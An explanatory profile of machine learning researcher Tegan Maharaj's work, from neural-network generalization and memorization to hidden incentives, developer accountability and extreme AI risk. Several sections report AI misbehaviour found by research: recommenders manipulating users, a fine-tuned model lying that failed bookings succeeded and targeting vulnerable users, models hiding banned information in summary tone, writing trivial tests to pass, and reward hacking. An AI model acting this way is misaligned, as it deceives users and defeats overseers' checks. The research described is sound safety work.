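# Tegan Maharaj on hidden incentives, extreme AI risk and responsible machine learning

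## Career and early work on how neural networks generalize

Tegan Maharaj is a machine learning researcher, an assistant professor in the Department of Decision Sciences at HEC Montréal and a core academic member of Mila, the Montréal institute for artificial intelligence. Maharaj studies how learning systems behave outside the conditions in which their developers trained and tested them. This matters for AI safety because much of what people know about a trained model comes from tests, and the results apply to real use only as far as it resembles the tests. In Mila's profile *Tegan Maharaj*, Maharaj describes an interest in "what goes into" deep models, meaning the data but also the design of the task, the loss function and the society in which people use the system. Later papers cover a system's incentives to change its own data, the accountability of developers and extreme risks from AI.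 The early papers are about the narrower question of why neural networks work on new data at all.

According to HEC Montréal's profile *Tegan Maharaj*, Maharaj earned a bachelor's degree in biology and computer science and a master's in computer science at Bishop's University, then a PhD in computer engineering at Polytechnique Montréal. Maharaj did the doctoral work at Mila under Christopher Pal and submitted the thesis in May 2022, while an assistant professor at the University of Toronto's Faculty of Information. Maharaj's work in Toronto was on using AI to forecast and mitigate risk, according to a profile from those years by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Maharaj returned to Montréal after four years in Toronto, according to *Tegan Maharaj*, a speaker's biography from the digital arts festival MUTEK.

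### Training, generalization and shift

Maharaj's doctoral thesis, *Generalizing in the Real World with Representation Learning* (2022), introduces the subject with photographs of birds. Nobody knows how to write rules that turn pixel values into the name of a species, but it is easy to collect photographs labelled with the right name. A developer who wants a bird-naming app therefore shows a model many labelled photographs. A loss function gives each of the model's answers a number, which is larger when the answer is further from the right one, and training changes the model's parameters in small steps that lower the average loss.

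An app that names birds in photographs is only useful if it also works on photographs outside its training set. Generalization is how well it does this. Developers estimate it by holding back some labelled photographs as a test set. A model that does well on the training photographs but badly on the test set has overfitted.

That estimate rests on the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption that all data points are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. If it holds, the average loss on a large enough sample is close to the average loss on all the data the app will receive. A real bird app would violate this assumption within weeks. If one user uploads ten pictures of the same robin, those pictures are not independent. If the training photographs were taken in July and users take theirs in January, the data has undergone distributional shift, a change over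 time in the distribution of the data a model receives. The shift may affect only the inputs, with more snow and fewer warblers in the pictures, or it may change the relation between input and label, as when ornithologists split one species into two and some old labels become wrong. Maharaj separates out a further assumption, which researchers state less often, that the sample represents the population they care about. Photographs from keen birdwatchers with long lenses may not represent the ones other users take with their phones.

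### Zoneout and MovieFIB

Regularization is any technique that helps a model generalize. In the mid-2010s the most popular method was dropout, which sets a random selection of a network's units to zero at each training step. Recurrent neural networks read a sequence one element at a time and carry a hidden state, a vector of numbers, from each step to the next. Dropout worked poorly on their recurrent connections because zeroing part of the hidden state destroys information the network has stored and weakens the gradient, the training signal that travels back to earlier steps.

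Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues (2016), in *Zoneout*, proposed keeping the old value in place of the zero. Maharaj and David Krueger share first authorship. At each step a random mask picks some units, and those units hold their previous values while the rest update as usual:

h_t = d_t ⊙ h_{t−1} + (1 − d_t) ⊙ h̃_t

Here h̃_t is the ordinary update, d_t is a vector of random zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies element by element. Dropout would replace h_{t−1} with zero. At test time the network uses the expected value of the mask. The noise makes the network less sensitive to small disturbances in its state, while the copied values let information pass forward and gradients pass back. A reviewer asked whether the noise or the copying explained the benefit, so the team fixed one mask at the start of training and used it for every example. This network performed worse than one with no regularization,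 so the copying does not help without the randomness.

The team tested the method mainly on long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which were the standard recurrent design at the time. All figures are for test data, and lower is better in every row.

| Task | Plain LSTM | Recurrent dropout | Zoneout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, next character (bits per character) | 1.356 | 1.286 | 1.252 |
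| Penn Treebank, next word (perplexity) | 114.5 | 87.0 | 77.4 |
| Text8, next character (bits per character) | 1.408 | 1.401 | 1.336 |
| Handwritten digits, pixels in scrambled order (error) | 10.2% | 7.5% | 6.9% |

The word-level figure overstates zoneout's contribution. That network also used ordinary dropout on its non-recurrent connections, a method with which an earlier team had already reached 78.4, and a rival form of dropout had reached 73.4. On the digits, recurrent batch normalization alone reached 4.6%, and adding zoneout brought it to 4.1%, a record at the time. Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in large language models, and Maharaj lists the restriction to recurrent networks as a limitation.

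Researchers scored automatic video captions by counting the words they shared with one reference caption, although a good caption may share none. To address this problem, Maharaj, Ballas and colleagues (2016), in *A dataset and exploration of models for understanding video data*, introduced MovieFIB, which turned captioning into a test with definite answers. They took sentences from the audio narration that films carry for blind viewers, removed one word from each ("She ___ her head") and asked a model to supply it from the sentence and a clip of four or five seconds. Software generated the 348,998 questions.

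The team compared five models. One used only the text. Two added visual features, one from still frames and the other from short runs of frames that capture motion. The last two started from the trained text model, and one added still features while the other added both still and motion features. The text-only model got 34.4% of test questions right, and the best of the five got 35.7%, or 36.3% with a smaller vocabulary. People who saw the clip got 68.7% on a sample of 569 questions.

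The gap between people and models comes from how much each gained by seeing the clip, which raised human accuracy by 38 points and model accuracy by about one. Without it, people scored 30.2%, below the text-only model, which had learned the habits of professional narrators. One model did nearly as well with two frames per clip as with 25, so it was gaining little from movement. The human score is an imperfect upper limit, because raters judged the official answer "perfect" only about 80% of the time.

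A later test on the same principle, *FIBER* (2021), used 28,000 videos and still found a consistent gap between models and people. Both results predate the general-purpose models of 2026, which accept video directly and answer open-ended questions about it. The 2016 accuracies on single missing words don't indicate what these models can do.

### Do networks memorize?

The most influential of the early papers is about why deep networks generalize. Classical theory predicts that a model with more than enough parameters to memorize its training set will do so, and then fail on new data. Deep networks have far more parameters than they need, yet they do well on new data. One possible explanation was that training somehow keeps a network from using its full capacity. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues ruled this out in 2017 by showing that standard image networks could fit random labels perfectly. If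 networks can memorize random labels, perhaps they also memorize correctly labeled photographs.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested this by defining memorization as whatever a network does when it trains on noise, then checking whether the same network behaves the same way on real data. Maharaj, the seventh of eleven authors, reports having articulated this definition in discussion with Krueger, suggested the experiment on dataset size and run the one on critical samples (both described below).

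The team used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and made two kinds of noise from them by replacing either the images or the labels with random values. They first tested whether some examples were easier to learn than others. They trained a network for a single pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data it got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. On random images the differences were no larger than chance would produce. If the network memorized each example separately, like entries in a lookup table, all examples should be equally easy, so the spread on real data suggests that the examples share patterns, which some fit better than others.

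Adding examples also lengthened training far more on noise than on real data. A new photograph of a cat is partly redundant once a network has trained on many others, whereas the network has to store each random image separately.

Arpit and colleagues used a measure called the critical sample ratio to track how complicated a network's function becomes as it learns. They called an image a critical sample if changing each pixel by at most r could change the network's answer. They set r at 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change too small for a person to notice. The ratio is the share of critical samples in a dataset. A high ratio means that many images lie close to a boundary between classes, as they would if the boundaries were very intricate. Networks trained on noise ended with higher ratios than networks trained on real data.

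In the central experiment, the team gave between 20% and 80% of the training images random labels and measured accuracy on clean images that the network had not seen. This accuracy peaked early, before the network had fitted its training set, and then fell as the network fitted the false labels. The critical sample ratio rose steeply over the same period. The network had learned the simple, general patterns first and memorized afterwards.

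The team also trained networks with various regularizers at many strengths, and compared how well each network fitted random labels with how well it did on real test images. Dropout, especially combined with adversarial training (training on deliberately perturbed images), hindered the fitting of random labels with little loss of performance on real data. Zhang and colleagues had argued that explicit regularization is not the main reason networks generalize. The new result is consistent with that claim, but shows that regularization can slow memorization.

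From here the paper reaches its conclusion about capacity. It defines the effective capacity of a learning algorithm A, meaning the network together with its training procedure, as the set of all functions the algorithm could arrive at on some dataset:

EC(A) = { h : there is a dataset D such that h ∈ A(D) }

The set of functions an algorithm can learn across all possible datasets includes some that merely memorize, because random labels are a possible dataset. This set does not depend on the data the network actually trains on. Yet the same algorithm produces a function that generalizes when trained on photographs and one that memorizes when trained on noise. A number computed from the algorithm alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the authors asked for measures of capacity that take the data into account.

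That argument is hard to fault, but it rules out a class of explanations without supplying one, and the authors write that "it is unclear why they find generalizable solutions on real data". The experiments depend on noise being a fair stand-in for memorization, and a network might memorize parts of a real dataset in some other way. Maharaj writes that the paper "refuted" the lookup-table conjecture, which is stronger than the paper's own wording, but concedes that the experiments covered only images and that more realistic kinds of noise could have given a fuller picture. A workshop paper by Maharaj, Krueger and Tim Cooijmans, which the thesis reprints, applied the method to recurrent networks. Surprisingly, on a character-prediction task the networks could not fit noise at all, either on the full dataset or on an eighth of it, so how readily a network memorizes evidently depends on its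 design as well as on the data.

### What later work confirmed and qualified

The finding soon had a practical use. If a network fits correctly labelled examples first, then examples with a low loss early in training are probably the correctly labelled ones, and a developer can use this to clean a messy dataset. *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls the principle a cornerstone of methods for learning from noisy labels. Support has also come from models that did not exist in 2017. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) finds that image-generating diffusion models start to produce good new samples at one point in training and start to reproduce their training data only much later. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) compared what different networks had learned and concluded that they have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize".

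The order can reverse. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), both small and large networks learned modular arithmetic from data containing some false answers, and they fitted the false answers before the true ones. The proposed explanation is that a false label can affect the network more strongly than a true one under full-batch training, where every update uses the whole dataset. Arpit and colleagues had instead trained on small random batches of images. Learning patterns first therefore seems to be a strong tendency under common conditions rather than a law, and anyone who filtered the arithmetic data by early loss would risk keeping the false answers.

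Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that models in the GPT family can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They find that models memorize until this capacity is full and only then begin to generalize. This finding and the 2017 result can both be true, despite the apparent contradiction, because the 2025 paper compares datasets of increasing size, while the 2017 paper follows a single training run. The newer result also fits the older paper's main point, since how much a model memorizes depends on how much data it has to fit.

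The view that memorization is the opposite of learning has held up less well. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) cites studies in which memorization did not lead to overfitting, and one in which it was necessary for high test accuracy. A network may need to store rare cases that no general pattern covers.

### The argument of the thesis

Maharaj connects these papers by arguing that turning "learn from experience" into "optimize this metric on this dataset" brings in assumptions "whose soundness is seldom investigated". One is the i.i.d. assumption, and another is that the metric measures what people want, which the word-overlap scores for captions did not. In the introduction, Maharaj argues that deploying first and asking questions later is neither sufficient nor appropriate where the stakes are high, and cites discrimination in hiring and in predicting reoffending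 as harms that have already happened.

The conclusion explains why benchmark success can mislead. Deep learning has done best with images, text, speech and games, where data are highly structured and cheap to collect in bulk, and where systems are used in conditions close to those they were trained in. Climate, epidemiology and environmental assessment offer similar structure, but large clean datasets are often harder to get and the conditions of use differ from those of training. Maharaj does not expect scale to solve this. More data and computing power improve performance on the chosen metric, but they also scale up bias, distributional shift and the gap between the metric and what people want.

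Maharaj's preferred remedies are learning to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar data and specifying tasks better. Where neither is good enough, researchers should test systems before release, in simulated worlds or with unit tests, which are very simple environments that show whether a learning algorithm picks up one particular behaviour. Maharaj also warns that a purely technical approach is "doomed to failure", because people build these systems and use them on other people.

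The chapters support some of this better than the rest. The memorization experiments show directly that the data shape what a network learns, and MovieFIB shows how much the choice of test matters, but neither studies a system after deployment. The thesis's own experiments on shift after deployment are simulations. One models epidemic contact tracing, and the other, from a paper with Krueger and Jan Leike, models a recommender system that changes its own audience.

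## Hidden incentives for a learning system to change its own data

A news site might score its recommendation system by how accurately it predicts which article each user will click. The system can raise its score by learning more about the users, as the operator intends. It can also make users easier to predict, either by recommending articles on one interest until it crowds out the others or by driving away people whose clicks are hard to guess. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied which learning algorithms will use the unintended method.

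Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues first presented the project's central idea in *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a paper for a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning, with Shane Legg of DeepMind as a fourth author. In the thesis, Maharaj reports having conceived of the experiments as unit tests, suggested the ones on content recommendation and written most of the text about them.

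### Shift that a system causes itself

Auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) is distributional shift caused by an algorithm's own predictions or actions. Snow in a bird app's January photographs is ordinary shift, because the app doesn't cause the snow. An example of ADS is a news site's inflammatory recommendations attracting users with extreme views and putting off moderate ones. A recommender can also change what a given user wants to read. People are more likely to believe a false story they have seen before, which may make them more likely to click on similar ones.

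Researchers knew about such feedback loops before they had this name. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical model that rated asthmatic patients as lower risk from pneumonia. Those patients had done well because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that trusted the rating and treated them less aggressively would have undone the pattern the model had learned. Researchers on performative prediction also study predictions that alter the outcomes being predicted. The 2020 paper focuses more on whether training rewards a system for causing such changes.

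ADS can be desirable. A system that warns drivers of an imminent collision is meant to make them brake in time, which changes the system's own data. A system can also cause ADS without having an incentive to do so. If developers scored the warning system only on whether the predicted crashes happened, every successful warning would count as a mistake, and the system would be causing ADS against its incentive. For the recommender, by contrast, driving away unpredictable users raises its score but defeats the operator's purpose.

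### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would raise the learner's measured performance. It is revealed if the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. "Hidden" therefore means hidden from the learner, though developers may not know about the incentive either.

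The recommender has an incentive to drive users away whenever some types of user are easier to predict than others. A training method hides this incentive if it doesn't account for how recommendations affect the audience. A different method may reveal the incentive without the recommender acting on it, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which articles drive people away.

Developers routinely hide incentives from learning systems, for example by keeping the test set out of training to hide the incentive to fit its answers. Krueger and colleagues think hiding incentives is also useful when nobody can write a metric that penalizes every form of manipulation. They distinguish hiding an incentive from banning the behavior, since a recommender with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them incidentally. They think removing the incentive is often better than rewarding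 the recommender for keeping preferences fixed, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons.

Developers may rely on an incentive staying hidden without knowing what hides it, so an apparently harmless change to the training method could reveal it. Revealed incentives are hard to detect in a realistic system, because a learner may fail to pursue one through bad luck or lack of capacity. Krueger and colleagues therefore built environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

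### Myopic learners and outer loops

Changing the audience today can improve only later predictions, so an obvious way to hide the incentive is to make the learner myopic, optimizing only its immediate reward. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards for its actions, developers normally weight a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Setting γ to 0 removes all future rewards from the objective.

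But developers often add a second layer of training around the first. In meta-learning, an inner loop trains a model, and an outer loop uses the results to adjust how the inner loop learns. The paper focuses on population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel. Every T inner steps, PBT ranks the learners by performance and replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. It then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate.

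Population-based training (PBT) copies a learner's parameters as well as its settings, so it selects directly for behaviour. Suppose one recommender happens to have driven away its unpredictable users. The inner loop did not reward this, but the recommender is now more accurate than the others, so PBT copies it. This happens even though the performance metric has not changed and each learner's own updates are still myopic.

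### The unit tests

One test is a prediction problem in which the learner guesses two numbers, y₁ and y₂, at each step. The environment draws both from normal distributions centred on zero, so the best guess for each is zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is σ², unless the learner's previous guess for y₂ was above 0.5, in which case y₁ is exactly zero. The more of these high guesses a learner makes, the worse it does on the test.

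The paper does not calculate the size of the incentive, but it follows from the set-up. A guess just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 (0.5 squared) to the expected squared error at the current step and removes σ² from the error at the next. A learner that took future error into account would therefore gain whenever σ² was more than 0.25. With σ = 1, always guessing zero gives an expected total error of 2 per step, and always guessing just over 0.5 for y₂ reduces this to about 1.25.

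The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, cooperating lowers the agent's immediate reward by 1/2. It also moves the agent to the lower row for the next step, where every reward is higher by 1. An agent that always defects averages −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. A myopic agent should nevertheless defect, which is what the designers want here. An agent fails if it cooperates more often than it defects.

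Ordinary learners with no outer loop almost always passed both tests. With PBT they often failed, especially when the population was large and the intervals between copying were short. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that gives up immediate reward, and frequent copying gives PBT more chances to copy that learner.

Krueger and colleagues expected PBT to cause failures because it evaluates learners over a longer period than the inner loop does. But failures also occurred when the PBT interval was one step, so that PBT evaluated only a single reward. They attribute this to the correlation between an agent's current policy and its previous move. A habitual cooperator has usually just cooperated, so it receives 0, while a habitual defector receives −1/2. PBT compares these rewards and copies the cooperator.

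They illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and receive 0. One switches to defection and earns 1/2, so PBT copies it over another agent. At the next step the copy earns 1/2, because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector falls to −1/2 and PBT overwrites it with the copy. If the example continues by the same rules, both defectors then earn −1/2 while the other three agents still earn 0. PBT starts turning the defectors back into cooperators, so defection never takes over, because it raises an agent's reward for only one step.

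The team ran two control experiments to tell the explanations apart. They replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to maximize total reward over the interval. Agents then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, which supports the explanation based on a longer period.

The control for correlation was Q-learning, with γ set to 0 and no outer loop. This algorithm estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it, and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defection would average 0 and cooperation −1/2, so the agent would defect. But an agent that keeps repeating its previous move mostly gets the reward for defecting after defection (−1/2) or for cooperating after cooperation (0), so its estimate for cooperation can be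 at least as high as its estimate for defection.

In three of the five runs shown in the main text, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Those runs overstate how often this happens, since the appendix reports 10 failures in 30 runs. The team had also started each agent with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and fixed the starting state as "cooperated". Without that preparation, the agent always learned to defect. The failures did persist through runs of 50,000 steps, so the experiment shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives little idea of how common the problem would be in practice.

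### Context swapping

The proposed remedy, context swapping, places N learners in N separate copies of the environment and moves each learner to the next copy after every step. An agent that cooperates still loses 1/2 in reward, but the benefit of 1 goes to the next agent to enter that copy. Under PBT, cooperating therefore also raises a competitor's score.

In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in learners without PBT, and it prevented majority cooperation in every Q-learning run. It worked less well for small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

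The method requires many copies of an environment that do not affect one another. A simulation can provide them, but a company with one real audience would have to split that audience into groups and hope the groups remained separate and similar.

### The simulated news service

The recommender experiment tested whether the same pattern appears in a setting closer to an application. The team simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on an article according to their interests. That user type then becomes more or less loyal to the service, depending on how much it likes the top article. More loyal types arrive more often. The user type's interest in the promoted type of article also grows slightly, and its other interests shrink in proportion.

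The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. In each of 20 trials, 20 learners worked in separate copies of the service that started with the same users. The team ran every trial with and without PBT, which replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate every ten steps.

Population-based training (PBT) raised accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further, and changed the mix of users sooner. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up the whole audience. More accurate recommenders might cause more drift however they were trained, so the team also compared learners at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those trained with PBT caused more shift than the others, while at low accuracy they caused less. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

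Here, context swapping had no noticeable effect on the shift under PBT, and without PBT it mainly slowed learning. The copies of the service start alike, but their audiences diverge, so swapping keeps giving the learner users who need different predictions. In the unit tests, by contrast, the rules are the same everywhere and one simple policy suits every copy.

The simulation shows that the same recommender caused more shift in the same environment once PBT was added, but it cannot show that real recommenders manipulate their users. Its designers wrote in the rule that promoting an article increases interest in it, and they call the environment "an extremely crude representation of reality". The results also depended on loyalty changing faster than interests and on the user types being about equally common at the start. The title of a later version of the paper, *Revealing the Incentive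 to Cause Distributional Shift*, fits this evidence well because the experiments create the incentive on purpose and vary only whether training reveals it.

Evidence about real audiences is harder to interpret. Flaxman and Goel, whom Krueger and colleagues cite, studied 50,000 internet users in the United States and found that using social media and search engines was associated with more exposure to opposing views, but also with greater ideological distance between users. Krueger and colleagues do not claim that hidden incentives are the main cause of polarization or fake news.

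### Language models trained on feedback

The unit tests evaluate learning algorithms, so they are awkward to apply to a finished language model. Someone would have to tell the model what its goal was, and the result might depend on the wording. *Steering Behaviour*, an Alignment Forum post by Evan Murphy and others, takes a different approach to testing language models for myopia. They expected models fine-tuned on human feedback to be non-myopic because that training scores a whole answer, so early words can earn credit for what they make possible later. The original training instead scores each prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word). They knew of no earlier public experiment that tested specifically for myopia, although the prisoner's dilemma test had measured the same property in learning algorithms.

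Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on approval or disapproval from simulated users. Within a few rounds, it learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, and to encourage drug use or violence when the user would reward it. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to these tactics, the model learned to identify them from hints in their background and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. Averaging over all users could easily hide this behavior, and standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no deterioration.

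Most of this behaviour is not ADS. In the conversations about drugs and violence, the user gives feedback on a single reply, so the model gains nothing by changing what happens later. In the closest case, users ask whether to try something harmful, act on the advice and then continue the conversation. Those who take the harmful action have a good experience and give higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. As in the news simulation, the researchers had built in the incentive, and they describe this set-up as unrealistic. But they did not program the tactics, which a general language model learned under an ordinary kind of training.

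Adding safety data during training improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

### Myopic training with approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, return to myopia as a safeguard. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains an agent only on the reward for its present action, but adds an overseer's judgement of how useful that action will be later. At each step the agent maximizes

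r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. The agent can still learn to act with the future in view, but only through plans that the overseer expects to work. In the terms of the 2020 paper, an incentive to manipulate later rewards may still be present, but the training is meant to hide it.

In one experiment, a language model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for English applicants than for Welsh ones. With MONA, its score was close to the best possible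 without using nationality. In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass, while MONA led to a lower measured reward but better programs.

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the outcome when a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision. The agent was still trained myopically, but it again learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, because the approval now reflected what happened next. PBT had undone myopia in a similar way, by selecting learners on rewards that their earlier actions had affected.

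MONA also does not prevent harmful actions that are rewarded immediately, so it would not by itself have stopped the single-reply manipulation that Williams and colleagues observed. It can reduce performance too, since an agent will not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues presented it as preparation for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025.

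They advise keeping the real outcomes of an agent's actions out of the approval signal. The PBT results suggest that developers would need to apply the same rule when choosing between trained agents. If a company trains several agents myopically and keeps whichever earns the most in use, it has added its own outer loop, and may select an agent that earns more because that agent has changed its users.

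## Accountable developers, agentic systems and extreme AI risk

The hidden-incentives experiments used small learners in simulated worlds. Maharaj explains the concern about larger systems in a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology. Maharaj writes that life on earth might not always continue, though it has survived such a wide range of conditions that people easily feel it will. Life coped with past changes because it had time to adapt and plenty of redundancy. People are now changing the world faster than ever and destroying much of its diversity. AI could speed this up, in ways that people understand and control less and less. Maharaj still sees "a real possibility of doing this right if we act now", because AI's early harms and its promise have made people willing to regulate it.

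The statement lists three research aims for the next one to five years. Maharaj wants to understand how models generalize in realistic conditions, including how long they work before they fail. A second, more practical aim is to develop methods for building AI safely, such as simulated environments for testing systems before release and unit tests that outside auditors could use. An auditor with access to a company's training method could run it on the prisoner's dilemma test to see whether it produces agents that cooperate. Maharaj also wants to define problems such as pollution and epidemic disease clearly enough for other machine learning researchers to work on them.

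Auditors need specific claims to check and enough access to check them. Maharaj has co-written several papers on developers' obligations to the public, all with many authors, so the arguments are not hers alone.

### Verifiable claims

By 2019 more than 80 organizations had adopted ethical principles for AI, but outsiders could rarely tell whether a company was following its principles. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed that developers make verifiable claims. A verifiable claim is falsifiable, and people can use evidence and arguments to judge how likely it is to be true. A promise to act in society's interests is too vague to qualify, but a promise to follow published rules on data use is better because an outsider could compare the rules with the company's records.

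The report has 59 authors, in rough order of contribution, and Maharaj is eleventh. A note explains that only the five lead authors necessarily endorse all of it. They recommend ten mechanisms for supporting claims:

| Group | Mechanism | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | An independent check on claims that depend on confidential information |
| Institutions | Red team exercises | A search for weaknesses by people thinking like attackers |
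| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties | Payment for outsiders who report flaws |
| Institutions | Incident sharing | Knowledge of failures that companies have reason to hide |
| Software | Audit trails | A log of the steps in building and running a system |
| Software | Interpretability | Insight into how a model reaches its outputs |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Training and use of models with less exposure of personal data |
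| Hardware | Secure hardware | Protection for data and models even if an attacker gets into the rest of the machine |
| Hardware | Precise measurement of computing power | A way to notice work that a company has not reported |
| Hardware | Computing power for academics | The means for researchers outside industry to test its claims |

One of their examples is the claim that a developer keeps user data private. A developer can support it with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the data reveal patterns in a group but little about any one person. Suppose an app asks its users whether they take illegal drugs. Each user secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If a share p of users take drugs, the expected share of "yes" answers is

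p/2 + 1/4

If 40% answer "yes", the company can estimate that 30% take drugs. But it learns little from one person's "yes", because a quarter of those who don't take drugs also answer "yes".

The standard measure of how strong this protection is is called ε. A method is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. In the survey, someone who takes drugs answers "yes" with probability 3/4 and someone who doesn't with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. The company can now state a value for ε instead of saying "we keep your data private", and an expert could show if that value is wrong.

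An auditor could read the code to confirm that it adds the promised noise, but would also need to know that the company runs that code. A hardware technique called remote attestation can provide cryptographic proof of which version is running.

Even a correct claim of this kind can mislead. Differential privacy only limits what the data reveal about any individual's participation, but many people would expect privacy to mean that nobody can learn anything new about them from a dataset. For example, a study linking smoking to cancer lets an insurer draw conclusions about every smoker, including those who took no part. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask whether anyone could scrutinize a claim in theory and who is in a position to do so.

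Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) updated the proposals in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, a *Science* paper with 12 authors, including Maharaj. They kept the seven institutional and software mechanisms and left out the hardware ones. They stressed that audits build trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has real consequences. By then Twitter had offered bounties for finding bias in its image-cropping algorithm, and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, was running a database of AI incidents.

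These efforts have not solved the original problem. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that the market still cannot tell responsible AI from imitations of it and so does not reward it. One reason it gives is that evaluators examine models in isolation rather than studying their effects in the world. Maharaj's thesis makes a similar complaint about benchmarks.

### Increasingly agentic systems

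Checking a claim about a system's behaviour is harder when the system works out for itself how to do its job. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, try to anticipate the harms this could cause. Maharaj is the last of 22 authors, and a note lists Maharaj among the major contributors to both the framing and the writing. The group doesn't draw a line between agents and other systems. They name four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

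- underspecification, the degree to which it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so
- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if it had a measurable objective
- long-term planning, the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future

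A more agentic system can review research given only a topic, whereas someone using a search engine has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the summary. Chan and colleagues don't count a factory robot as agentic, even if it runs for months without an operator, because it affects only the product it is making. They also cite the hidden-incentives experiments as evidence that a simple predictor can become more agentic because of how developers train it.

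Some of the harms they foresee are slow and spread across society. A recommender can gradually change what its users want, for example, without any single recommendation looking harmful. People could also lose the power to govern themselves collectively if governments and companies hand decisions to systems whose plans nobody can explain, or if a small "coding elite" gains still more control through the systems it builds.

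Other harms are harder to predict. In one case of reward hacking, a system playing a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points and never finished the race. Chan and colleagues also discuss goals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as acquiring money or avoiding shutdown. In a 2022 study, language models expressed such goals more often after more reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues warn against overstating this result, since a model that expresses a goal may not act on it.

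Critics object that talk of AI agency hides the people behind the systems, including designers and poorly paid data workers. Chan and colleagues share this concern but defend talking about AI agency, because people who assume that machines cannot have agency will not notice when they give up their own. A system's agency also doesn't reduce human responsibility, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. This comparison doesn't settle who counts as the employer when one company trains a model, a second builds a product on it and a customer gives it a task.

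The group also considered whether frequent failures would keep agentic systems out of use, and correctly expected hype and investment to outweigh the failures. By late 2026 companies were widely using agents that carry out long software tasks with little supervision. The group had been more cautious about capability, and had declined to predict that much more agentic systems would arrive soon.

### The argument about extreme risk

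In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), including Maharaj, argue for preparing for AI systems more capable than people. *Science* published the 25-author paper the day before an international AI summit in Seoul. An earlier draft had already attracted wide attention, according to the Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024).

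The argument starts from the speed of AI progress. Spending on training the leading models was tripling each year, while chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these rates imply that the effective computing power used to train a leading model was growing about tenfold each year. The authors concluded that people must take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform humans in many critical domains within the current decade or the next.

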